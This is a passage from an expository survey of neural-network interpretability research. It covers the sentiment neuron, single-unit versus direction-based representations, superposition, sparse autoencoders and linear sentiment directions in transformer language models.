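Deleting the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points. On SST, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, which is two sentences out of the 1,821 in the standard test set. That change is too small to support Donnelly and Roegiest's interpretation that the neuron can interfere.

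The same caution applies to another of their experiments, in which they deleted each unit in turn and retrained the classifier every time. With the most helpful deletion, the classifier labeled seven more SST sentences correctly, which raised its accuracy to 92.15 percent. Among 4,096 deletions, one would probably do that well by luck.

Both groups could find support for their view in the IMDB column. Using all the units scores 0.82 points higher than using the neuron alone, and 0.51 points higher than using all the units except the neuron. Both gains are small because the neuron and the rest of the network hold largely the same information.

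IMDB was also the most favourable dataset for the neuron. On the three sets of short texts, the neuron alone was about three percentage points less accurate than the full representation. On SST, using only the neuron raised the error rate from 8.24 to 11.48 percent, or about 39 percent more mistakes. A full-length IMDB review usually expresses its opinion several times, so a running estimate has more chances to end up correct than it does on a single sentence, which may express the opinion only once.

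Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a classifier on 100 randomly chosen units and repeated this 1,000 times on SST. The sentiment neuron scored in the lower tail of the results, below most of these classifiers. Each draw had only a 2.4 percent chance of including the neuron, so its presence can't explain the result. They also removed units one at a time, starting with those with the largest weights. Accuracy fell to the level of the sentiment neuron only when about 100 units remained.

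This is strong evidence that the network holds sentiment information outside the neuron, but much weaker evidence that the neuron is ordinary, since it takes about 100 ordinary units to match it. Donnelly and Roegiest report that a few other single units came close to its accuracy, but many predicted sentiment poorly.

In the terms used earlier, the sentiment neuron is readable but not exhaustive. On IMDB, the other units add little to the neuron's predictions, so OpenAI's statement that it "contains almost all of the sentiment signal" is roughly right in that sense. It would be wrong to conclude that the other units contain little of the signal.

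The experiment doesn't show how the information got into the other units. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron from the classifier's input only after the network had processed each review. During processing, the network used the neuron's value at each step to update all the other units at the next, so those units could hold traces of its earlier values. Testing whether the network would represent sentiment without the neuron would require holding the neuron at zero while the network processed each review, then training a classifier on the other units.

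### One word at the end

The cell states after the last byte may not represent all parts of the review equally. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this by adding "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test example while keeping its original label. Their classifier used all the units.

| Test set | Unchanged | "Wonderful" added | "Terrible" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 91.76% | 52.17% | 72.16% |
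| MR | 87.52% | 57.22% | 59.52% |
| CR | 91.38% | 77.06% | 48.01% |
| IMDB, one word added | 92.28% | 91.16% | 90.69% |
| IMDB, ten words added | 92.28% | 50.30% | 53.17% |

Adding a single word brought accuracy on SST close to chance. One extra word hardly affected accuracy on IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, but ten extra words did.

Some of this drop may be reasonable, since a person might also hesitate over a complaint followed by "Wonderful", or take the word as sarcasm. But a reader wouldn't ignore a whole sentence because of one word after it. The result fits Radford and colleagues' description of the neuron as a running estimate of the *local* sentiment. In many reviews, the last passage has the same sentiment as the whole, so an ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish an estimate of local sentiment from an estimate of overall sentiment. The test with "Wonderful"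 used all the units, so it doesn't show how far the neuron itself moved, although its jumps at strong words suggest that it moved a good deal.

Donnelly and Roegiest found that they could avoid the problem by averaging each unit's value over the whole text. With "Wonderful" added, the averages still gave 89.13 percent accuracy on SST, partly because ten extra characters can't change an average over a hundred very much. The averages were less accurate than the final values on ordinary short texts, scoring 88.03 percent on SST compared with 91.76 percent. They did slightly better than the final values on IMDB, where using both together did best, with 93.86 percent.

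A classifier trained on the averages also gave substantial weight to more units than one trained on the final values. So how much a single neuron stands out depends partly on when and how the researcher reads the network.

Neither method handled indirect opinions well. The two classifiers shared between 30 and 40 percent of their errors. One shared error was a film review that imagined putting Orwell, Kafka, George Lucas and several others in a blender, which expresses an opinion without using any of the usual opinion words.

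### Does the language model use the unit?

These accuracy figures all come from probes, so they don't show whether the language model itself uses the neuron. To test this, Radford and colleagues generated reviews with the neuron's value fixed at +1 or −1 at every step, and printed five random samples of each kind. The +1 samples include praise for trousers and a hammock, and the −1 samples include complaints about a blank package and a broken product. However, three of the five negative samples begin with something favourable, such as "Great little item". The researchers suggest this is because the training data contains over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

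Ten samples are enough to make an effect plausible, but too few to measure it. The paper doesn't report how often the generated text had the intended sentiment, or compare it with text generated while another unit was fixed. OpenAI's post calls the neuron "a direct dial" for sentiment, which is a stronger claim than the samples can support.

Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, a study of how easily someone could flood a website with fake reviews. They used a multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units, built on code published by NVIDIA. They took 1,000 real reviews from each of two datasets and used the network to generate 20 new reviews based on each of those reviews. A separate classifier, about 96 percent accurate on real reviews, then checked whether each new review had the same sentiment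 as the original.

| Share of generated reviews with the original's sentiment | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment neuron left alone | 63.2% | 71.0% |
| Sentiment neuron fixed at +1 or −1 | 70.7% | 70.1% |

Fixing the neuron helped by 7.5 points on Amazon reviews, far more than the standard errors of about one point, but made no clear difference on Yelp. Even on Amazon, almost three in ten generated reviews still had the wrong sentiment. The test may understate the neuron's influence, because the network had already processed a real review with the intended sentiment, and fixing the neuron only pushed further in the same direction. Setting the neuron to the opposite sentiment from the original review would be a more demanding test. The results support the view that the neuron affects the sentiment of the output, but suggest that other parts of the network do too.

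The deletion experiment doesn't contradict this. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from a classifier's input and never changed the language model, so their results would be the same whether or not the model relies on the neuron when it generates text. Fixing the neuron's value doesn't show that the model needs it either, since the model might still produce angry and happy reviews with the neuron disabled.

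### The same unit in other networks

A unit found in only one network could be an accident of that training run, so Radford and colleagues trained a second model with the same settings except for how they parameterised the weights. A later version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, submitted to a 2018 conference, reports that the second model's best single unit scored 92.42 percent on IMDB, close to the original's 92.30 percent.

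Others found similar units. In a sample run on SST from *sentiment discovery*, the code repository for NVIDIA's reproduction, an L1 probe using 107 of the 4,096 units scores 91.27 percent, and the top unit alone scores 86.71 percent. That gap of about four and a half points is somewhat larger than the one Donnelly and Roegiest measured on OpenAI's network. *Large Scale Language Modeling* (Puri, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) describes the wider NVIDIA project, which used 128 processors to cut the training time from a month to a few hours. The project's networks of the same size matched the original's overall accuracy on SST and IMDB to within a few points, and a network with twice as many units reached 93.8 percent on SST.

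In some of these networks the neuron has the opposite sign, so it rises with complaints and falls with praise. Donnelly and Roegiest saw this in their reproduction, and NVIDIA's developers got both signs. If you reverse the sign of a unit's cell state, along with the weights that produce its candidate value and the weights that carry its output to the rest of the network, every prediction stays the same. Training starts from random weights, so either sign can emerge. The sign matters only to someone who wants to generate a positive review and needs to know whether to raise or lower the neuron's value.

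The amount of training data matters more. In *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Freiburg, Denk (2018) trained similar networks on 0.2 million, 2 million and 20 million Amazon reviews. No sentiment unit emerged with 0.2 million, and results improved with more data. Using the same procedure, Denk found no unit for whether song lyrics are happy or sad in a network trained on fewer than 58,000 songs. Denk's networks used an ordinary LSTM, so the sentiment unit doesn't depend on the multiplicative version, though it may depend on a feature that both versions share. Radford and colleagues suggest that because an LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, they may make a concept more likely to line up with a single unit than with a direction that mixes many.

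## Why did researchers move from single neurons to directions?

The sentiment neuron fitted an older tradition of looking for concepts in individual units. A "grandmother neuron" is neuroscientists' term for a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one thing, such as a particular person. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) asked whether an artificial network could learn such cells from unlabelled pictures. They trained a network with a billion connections on frames from 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days, and then tested each neuron separately as a detector.

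The best neuron for detecting human faces was right 81.7 percent of the time, on a test where always answering "no face" is right 64.8 percent of the time. Another neuron scored 74.8 percent on cat faces and became famous in 2012 as the "cat neuron". The face neuron depended on the faces in the videos. When the researchers retrained the network without the frames in which a face-detection program had found a face, the best neuron scored only 72.5 percent on human faces.

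The cat neuron was therefore about ten points better than guessing. Even the face neuron's score overstates its accuracy, because the researchers used the test images to choose the neuron and its threshold. The training method also favoured single units. The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. Training penalised the activity of its units, and a network can reduce that penalty by representing a common pattern with a few strongly active units instead of many weakly active ones.

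### Are neurons better than random directions?

Researchers usually interpreted a neuron by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what those images had in common. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did this for both neurons and random directions, in networks that classify handwritten digits and photographs. The top images for a neuron might all be digits with the same kind of curved stroke, but the top images for a random direction had just as much in common. They concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning, rather than the individual units. They noted that word embeddings had already suggested this, since their directions are meaningful although their coordinates are arbitrary.

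If almost any direction looks meaningful by this test, passing it is poor evidence that a direction or a neuron is meaningful. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) got a different result with a stricter test in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They used images with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they compared the parts of the images where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent with the parts that show each concept. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. A unit counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04, a lenient threshold.

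They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer in AlexNet, an image classifier, so each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The number of different concepts that at least one unit detected fell by 80 percent. The rotation hadn't destroyed any information, since retraining the later layers gave 51.7 percent accuracy with the rotated units and 51.9 percent with the original ones.

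The two studies disagree partly because top images show only a direction's most extreme values. For one rotated direction, the top images consistently showed heads, but it scored lower over the whole dataset than the best single unit for heads. The rotation experiment is good evidence that the units in this layer are special. But it compares units with *random* directions, and someone looking for a gender direction doesn't pick it at random. A concept's best direction could still be a mixture of several units.

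### Two units for grammatical number

Perhaps the best case for single neurons comes from grammar. To predict the verb in "the boy near the cars greets", a language model has to retain the information that "boy" is singular as it processes "cars". Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a network with two layers of 650 units, trained only to predict words in Wikipedia text. They set each unit to zero in turn and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

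Two units stood out because setting them to zero seriously hurt the model's performance, unit 776 only when the subject was plural and unit 988 only when it was singular.

| Example | Whole network | One unit set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| "the boys near the car" | 92.0% | 48.0% (unit 776) |
| "the boy near the cars" | 87.2% | 54.2% (unit 988) |
| "the boys near the cars" | 99.0% | 78.3% (unit 776) |

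Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, so the network could no longer choose the correct verb when the two nouns differed in number. No other unit had this effect consistently. The main findings also held in networks trained from other random starting weights.

The researchers could also see how the units work. As in the sentiment network, the new value of a unit is c′ = f·c + i·g, where f is the fraction of the old value c to keep and i is the fraction of the candidate g to add. In an idealised version of the singular unit, f = 0, i = 1 and g = −1 at the word "boy", which sets the value to −1. During "near the cars", f = 1 and i = 0, so the value stays at −1 whatever the candidate is. When the verb is due, the unit's output weights turn this negative value into a higher probability for "greets". The real units follow this pattern closely, except that i isn't quite zero at the word after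 the subject. The researchers guess that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

Units 776 and 988 are readable and causal, but even they aren't exhaustive, because other units also carry information about the subject's number. Setting the two units to zero hardly affected performance on short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from all the other units, and it succeeded for several words after the subject. At the second noun, it was wrong almost every time the two nouns differed in number, because those other units track the most recent noun.

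### Selective units and important units

Lakretz and colleagues identified their units by the damage that removing them caused. Researchers more often looked for units that respond selectively to one class of input, on the assumption that such units matter most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested that assumption in image classifiers. They measured a unit's selectivity as

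(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8.

Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. The correlation between selectivity and the damage from removing the unit was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in networks for small photographs, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. They also found that networks that relied more on individual units generalised worse. As units were removed, networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they can only memorise, got worse faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that generalised best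 withstood the removals better than the five that generalised worst. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy hides what a selective unit does. They took a network that recognises 365 kinds of places and removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by just 0.06 points.

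For over half the units in the same layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Some large drops are expected when you pick the worst of 365 classes, but the affected classes also fit what the unit detected. Removing a waterfall unit, for example, hurt accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Selectivity did predict the size of a unit's largest drop on a single class.

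Both sets of results can be true, because a selective unit may matter a lot for a few inputs and hardly at all on average. For example, removing the grammar network's singular unit made little difference on a test set of natural sentences, few of which need it.

### One neuron, several meanings

Tolga Bolukbasi, who had described the gender direction in 2016, later found that neurons in language models can look far simpler than they are. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked at which sentences most activated a random selection of its final-layer neurons. For neuron 221, the theme of these sentences varied between datasets. The top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described dated historical events,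 and in novels they described people taking objects out of bags and pockets.

Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets from neurons and 82 percent of those from random directions, but in only 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. A typical neuron showed two or three different patterns across the four datasets. The result is therefore as much a reason to interpret directions carefully as it is a reason to doubt neurons.

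The explanation is partly geometric. Suppose the direction is (1, 0), questions about songs are near (3, 10) and sentences about dated events are near (3, −10). Both groups have a projection of about 3, although they are far apart. If one dataset contains only the songs and another only the events, the direction appears to have a consistent meaning within each dataset, but the two meanings differ. The four datasets did occupy separate regions of BERT's space, and similar sentences lay close together within each region.

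Some directions may still have a meaning that holds across datasets. In about 27 percent of neuron-word pairs in the novels, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. About 6 percent of all pairs showed the same trend in both the novels and one set of Wikipedia passages. If the trends in the two datasets were unrelated, the figure would be about 3 percent.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that neurons that raise the probability of one particular next word may escape the illusion, because their effect can be checked whatever text the model is reading. The study took each neuron's example texts from at least two sources, though the paper concedes that a neuron's strongest activations could still come from one narrow kind of text. Neurons tied to a single word are also the most likely to be simple.

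Many other neurons respond to unrelated things even within one dataset, a property called polysemanticity. One vision neuron responds to both poetry and dice. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent. GPT-4 may have missed a simple meaning for some of the others, but it is unlikely to have missed one for most of them.

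A group of neurons can identify a concept better than a single neuron can. Suppose one neuron responds to French text and to dates, and another responds to French text and to recipes. Neither identifies French on its own, but French is a good guess when both are active. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied such groups with sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to a small number of neurons. It found many polysemantic neurons in the Pythia family of language models, but small combinations of them often recovered a concept cleanly. A weighted sum of several neurons is a direction, so this result fits the newer view, though neurons remain relevant. Neuron-level work has continued on current models, with similar difficulties. In 2026, as described earlier, Veloso and Schütze disabled the neurons that mattered most for gender stereotypes, and the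 models also lost factual knowledge about gender.

### Why some axes are special

Individual neurons did well in AlexNet and the grammar network, but no better than random directions in BERT's final layer. The difference probably comes from how each network uses its coordinates.

Many layers apply a function to each coordinate separately. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by an eighth of a turn, we get (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged because neither number is negative. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The function's effect therefore depends on where the axes are. Researchers call such a set of axes a *privileged basis*.

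Aligning each concept with a single unit can help a network. The activation function can then cut off weak, irrelevant activity for one concept without affecting the others, whereas it would distort several concepts at once if the unit held a mixture. The same reasoning applies to the gates in the grammar and sentiment networks.

A transformer doesn't apply an activation function to each coordinate of its residual stream, so the stream's axes are as arbitrary as those of a word embedding. BERT's final-layer "neurons" were coordinates of this kind, so there was no reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. The hidden units in a transformer's feed-forward layers do form a privileged basis. But every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream, so researchers who want to read or steer a model usually work there and have to look for directions.

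### Three concepts in two dimensions

Feed-forward neurons are also polysemantic, and a privileged basis doesn't explain why. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons.

Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts, A, B and C. It can store them along three directions 120 degrees apart:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

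The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. If only A is present, the activation vector is (1, 0), and its projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two values of −0.5 are interference, since B and C are absent and their projections should be zero. If the next layer replaces negative numbers with zero, it recovers the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

If A and B are both present, the vector is their sum, (0.5, 0.87). The projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so removing the negative number leaves A and B each at half their real strength. If all three are present, the sum is (0, 0), the same as when none are present.

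Superposition therefore works well when concepts rarely occur together. If each concept appears in 1 percent of texts, independently of the others, only about 1 percent of the texts that contain any of them contain more than one. Both neurons here are also polysemantic. The second, for instance, is positive for B and negative for C.

However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. A network with two neurons could store just two concepts, along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both neurons would respond to both concepts, but a rotation would give each concept its own axis. No rotation could do this for the three concepts A, B and C, because there are only two axes.

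### How many concepts fit?

Large networks have much more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Garg and colleagues worked out what this allows by separating two claims that people often treat as one. *Linear representation* means that the activation vector is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its concept:

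activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Here z₁ is the strength of the first concept, a₁ is the vector that stores it, and m is the number of concepts. *Linear access* means that a probe can recover every strength with a single dot product. If b₁ is the probe for the first concept, its reading is

b₁ · activation = z₁(b₁·a₁) + z₂(b₁·a₂) + … + z_m(b₁·a_m)

The first term should equal z₁, and the remaining terms are interference.

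Suppose that at most k concepts are present at a time, with strengths no greater than 1, and that each contributes interference of at most μ. The total error is then at most kμ, so keeping it below a limit ε requires μ to be about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions are this close to perpendicular when d is proportional to (log m)/μ², which gives

d ∝ k² log m / ε²

Going from a thousand concepts to a million only doubles the number of neurons, but doubling the number of concepts present at once quadruples it. With the constants from the proof, about 22,000 neurons are enough for a million yes-or-no concepts with ten present at once, if the error only has to stay below 0.5.

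Garg and colleagues also proved that no other arrangement can do much better. For a fixed error, linear access requires at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k) neurons. If concepts only have to be represented linearly and the decoding can be non-linear, about k log(m/k) neurons are enough. A network could therefore store its concepts as directions and still hold too many for linear probes to read accurately. The lower bound also covers probes that only have to classify a concept as present or absent, so adding a threshold doesn't help much.

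These bounds describe what is possible and don't measure how many concepts any real model stores. If vectors can be long, the bounds also allow the vector that stores a concept to be almost perpendicular to the probe that reads it. The storage vectors of different concepts can then all point in nearly the same direction. If all the vectors have a length of about 1 and the errors are small, each concept's storage vector and probe are nearly the same, and the storage vectors of different concepts are nearly perpendicular.

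### Recovering the directions

If superposition is the problem, a researcher needs a way to find the stored directions without knowing the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder attempts this. It is a small network that takes an activation vector x, computes a long list of strengths z, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from them:

z = max(0, Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d

Each column of D is one direction in the learned list. Training minimises

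‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

so the autoencoder has to rebuild x accurately while keeping the total strength low. This is the same idea as the penalty on Le and colleagues' network, but the input is now another network's activations and not a picture.

The example with A, B and C shows why the penalty helps. When only B is present, the vector is (−0.5, 0.87). A list that contains B's own direction can rebuild this vector with a strength of 1, while a list with only the neuron axes and their opposites needs 0.5 of one and 0.87 of another, a total of 1.37. The penalty is lower for the first list, so training favours the direction that the network used.

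Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find many interpretable directions in language models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, found at Anthropic. But autoencoders don't always give the best direction for a known concept. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which autoencoder directions did not consistently beat simple linear baselines at probing.

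Finding the right directions also doesn't explain how the network uses them. According to a 2025 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research website, if two layers both store concepts in superposition, the weights between them are in superposition too. Many of the apparent connections between concepts are then only interference.

The penalty can also produce misleading directions. Suppose a network stores "red" as (1, 0) and "circle" as (0, 1), so a red circle is (1, 1). Representing a red circle with both directions requires a total strength of 2, while a single direction for red circles requires only 1.41. An autoencoder with enough room can therefore reduce the penalty by learning a separate direction for each combination. For three colours and three shapes, it would learn nine directions, although the network uses six.

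### What the hypothesis claims

The red circle example comes from Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who discusses it without the arithmetic in the 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks use directions to represent some or many of their features, from a strong version, in which they represent all or nearly all of their features this way.

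Neither version says exactly what it means to represent something as a direction. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch gave a precise account in 2023 for concepts with two values, such as masculine and feminine. A language model multiplies its final activation vector h by an output vector for each word, and turns the results into probabilities. If u is the output vector, then

log [ p(queen) / p(king) ] = h · (u_queen − u_king)

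If the differences for all such pairs point in the same direction, projecting h onto that one direction measures how strongly the model favours feminine words over masculine ones.

Steering needs a different vector from reading. Suppose the output differences for gender and for French over English are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to h changes the gender but also makes French words more likely, whereas adding (1, −0.75) changes only the gender. Park and colleagues showed that a suitable way of measuring lengths and angles makes the two kinds of vector correspond, and makes concepts that can vary separately perpendicular. This explains how reading and steering can both be linear yet use different vectors, though it covers only concepts that appear as a choice between two words.

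Saurez and colleagues argue that the design of transformers makes linear structure necessary. They prove that if a linear map can read a concept in every context, the relevant information must lie in the same subspace each time. They also trained a small transformer to do modular division, and replaced its linear output layer with a non-linear one. The model got about 95 percent of the answers right, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20 percent. In the training runs where the probe succeeded, the model had arranged the numbers in a circle, as transformers often do for such tasks.

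The experiment is good evidence that a linear output layer encourages linear structure. The theorem is weaker than the paper's language of "necessity" suggests, because it *assumes* that a linear map can extract the concept. It doesn't rule out concepts that only the model's non-linear layers can extract, such as gender in the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, where gender was the product of two coordinates.

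### The argument over the strong version

Smith accepts the weak version and thinks the strong one is probably false. Finding many concepts that are directions doesn't show that the rest are too, especially when researchers use methods that can only find directions. Some research plans depend on the strong version. One proposal is to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe, but this would miss anything the model doesn't represent as a feature.

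The plan also assumes that people can understand each direction's meaning on its own. Smith gives the example of a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. The variable has a clear role in the computation but doesn't correspond to anything in the input or output, so looking at the texts that activate it wouldn't explain it.

Smith's deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program probably represents the board explicitly, but it needn't explicitly represent the rule for how knights move. Many small processes could together produce legal knight moves, and Dennett calls such knowledge tacit. Not all knowledge can be explicit, because something has to use each explicit representation, and if that always required another one, the chain would never end.

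In the discussion below *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, one reader objected that existing methods can't distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people don't understand. Smith replied that a mechanism which clearly does something but doesn't work through separate one-dimensional directions would count against the hypothesis, and suggested circular features as a likely case. A defender could save the hypothesis by loosening the definition of a feature, but it would then predict less. The same reader had helped run a large-scale test of steering vectors, which found that steering worked poorly for many concepts. As the reader acknowledged, this is only weak evidence against the strong hypothesis, because a concept can have a direction that the researcher failed to find.

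Smith later wrote that the essay should have been more confident, with "is wrong" in its title instead of "could be wrong". Smith thinks the problem of the endless chain always refuted the idea that a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it. The argument is convincing against that idea, because a list of features doesn't explain how the model computes or uses them. It is less convincing against the narrower claim that models store their working variables as directions, whether or not people can interpret them. Smith finds that claim more defensible but is still sceptical of it.

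## Is sentiment a single direction in transformer language models?

The axes of a transformer's residual stream are arbitrary, so there is no particular reason to expect a transformer to represent sentiment in one neuron, as the network of Radford and colleagues did. It could still have a sentiment direction. In 2023, Tigges and colleagues looked for one in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), adds models from the Gemma, Qwen and StableLM families.

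### Five estimates of the direction

The researchers wrote film reviews from a template: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". In each review, both blanks held positive words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both held negative ones, such as "horrible" and "hated". The researchers recorded the residual stream at 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, then used five methods to estimate a sentiment direction in each layer.

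Three of the methods were the mean difference, a linear probe and the first principal component. The fourth, k-means, sorts the vectors into two clusters without using the labels and takes the difference between the cluster centres. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), searches for the direction that most affects the model's answer. It swaps the components along a candidate direction between a positive and a negative review, measures how far the predicted next word moves towards the opposite sentiment, and adjusts the direction step by step to increase that movement.

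In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 (k-means and DAS) to 0.99 (mean difference and probe). A random direction had a cosine of at most 0.03 with each of the five. Tigges and colleagues concluded that all five methods approximate the same direction, with some noise.

The agreement is far beyond chance, but a cosine of 0.73 still means the directions are 43 degrees apart. The directions agreed less in some of the models added in 2024. In StableLM-3B, the cosine between the k-means and DAS directions was 0.30. If the two clusters had matched the positive and negative labels exactly, k-means would have given the mean difference. The cosine between the k-means and mean-difference directions was only 0.50, so sentiment evidently wasn't the most obvious way to divide the adjectives in that model.

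As expected, the directions spread over many coordinates instead of lining up with a single neuron.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the directions work on ordinary text by projecting words from web pages onto them and asking GPT-4 to label the words as positive, neutral or negative. They report that, for words in the top and bottom 0.1 percent of projections in the smallest GPT-2, the sign of the projection matched GPT-4's label 81 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the method. Most words in the middle of the range were neutral. This is good evidence that extreme projections indicate strong sentiment, but we can't conclude much from it about whether the projection can rank mildly positive words.

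### Does the model use one direction or several?

The main causal test used film review phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The researchers gave each phrase to Pythia-1.4b followed by "Review Sentiment:" and kept the 83 percent that it classified correctly. From these they made 460 pairs, each with a positive and a negative phrase of the same length. Then they patched the component along the sentiment direction at one layer and counted how often the model switched between "Positive" and "Negative". They also used DAS to train two- and three-dimensional subspaces.

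| What the researchers patched | Template reviews, answers flipped | SST phrases, answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS, one direction | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| DAS, two dimensions | 95.5% | 49.0% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 95.5% | 39.4% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

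The direction that DAS learned from a few dozen adjectives in one template flipped more than half of the answers about real reviews, which is strong evidence that the direction has a causal role. The directions from the other four methods flipped at most about a third as many, so the differences between the five estimates matter a great deal. Some of DAS's advantage comes from training on the kind of outcome that the test measures. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit and can push activations to values they wouldn't normally take.

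Adding dimensions made the results worse in the first three rows, but this doesn't prove that sentiment is one-dimensional. If you take the best single direction and add a second one that the model ignores, patching the resulting plane should flip about as many answers as before. The lower score of 49.0 percent therefore reflects the particular plane that training found, rather than a limit on planes in general.

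Training can easily produce a bad second direction. Suppose a model judges a film by adding two coordinates, one for how well made the film is and one for how much it moved the reviewer, while a third coordinate holds something unrelated. If the template's adjectives differ only in the first coordinate, training will find that one, but nothing in the adjectives distinguishes the second coordinate from the third. The second direction will be whatever happens to help with a few dozen adjectives. If it includes the third coordinate, patching both directions on real reviews also swaps the unrelated information, and can work worse than patching one direction even though the model uses two dimensions of sentiment.

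Results from the smallest GPT-2 fit this explanation. Adding dimensions improved the score on the training sentences but not on a different set of sentences about characters' moods, which is a common sign of overfitting. So these template reviews don't reveal a useful second direction, and they could hardly have done so, because they vary only between praise and condemnation.

Tigges and colleagues also ask whether they found a universal sentiment direction or only the first principal component of several directions that the model uses for different tasks. They suspect that the feature could be split further.

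They also found a direction that separates emotionally charged words, whether good or bad, from neutral ones. If x is this direction and y is the sentiment direction, positive words lie along x + y and negative words along x − y, so you could equally well say that the model has one direction for "positive" and another for "negative". Either description needs two dimensions. The sentiment direction alone can distinguish positive words from negative ones, but the three groups together form a V, with the neutral words at the point.

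### Commas and negation

Patching tests whether a direction can change the answer. To measure how much Pythia-2.8b depends on the DAS direction, Tigges and colleagues removed it at every word and every layer, replacing the component along it with its average value. They used SST reviews that the model had classified correctly and that contained at least one comma. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 percent. Since guessing would give 50 percent, the model lost 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. On the longer reviews from IMDB, removing the DAS direction reduced accuracy to 57 percent.

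Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered SST accuracy to 82 percent, a loss of 36 percent of the above-chance accuracy and almost half the loss from removing it everywhere. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have copied sentiment there from earlier words. The researchers call this the summarization motif.

The comma experiment also gives the study's best evidence that, at least at the commas, almost everything that mattered for this task lay along a single direction. When the researchers replaced the whole vector at each comma with the average comma vector, accuracy fell by 19 points, compared with 18 for the sentiment direction alone.

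The result was different at the words that carry the opinion. In the smallest GPT-2, nine attention heads, the components that move information between words, together perform most of the template task. Patching these heads' contribution at the adjective and verb flipped 97 percent of the answers. Patching only the part along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3 percent, so much of the useful information there lay in other directions.

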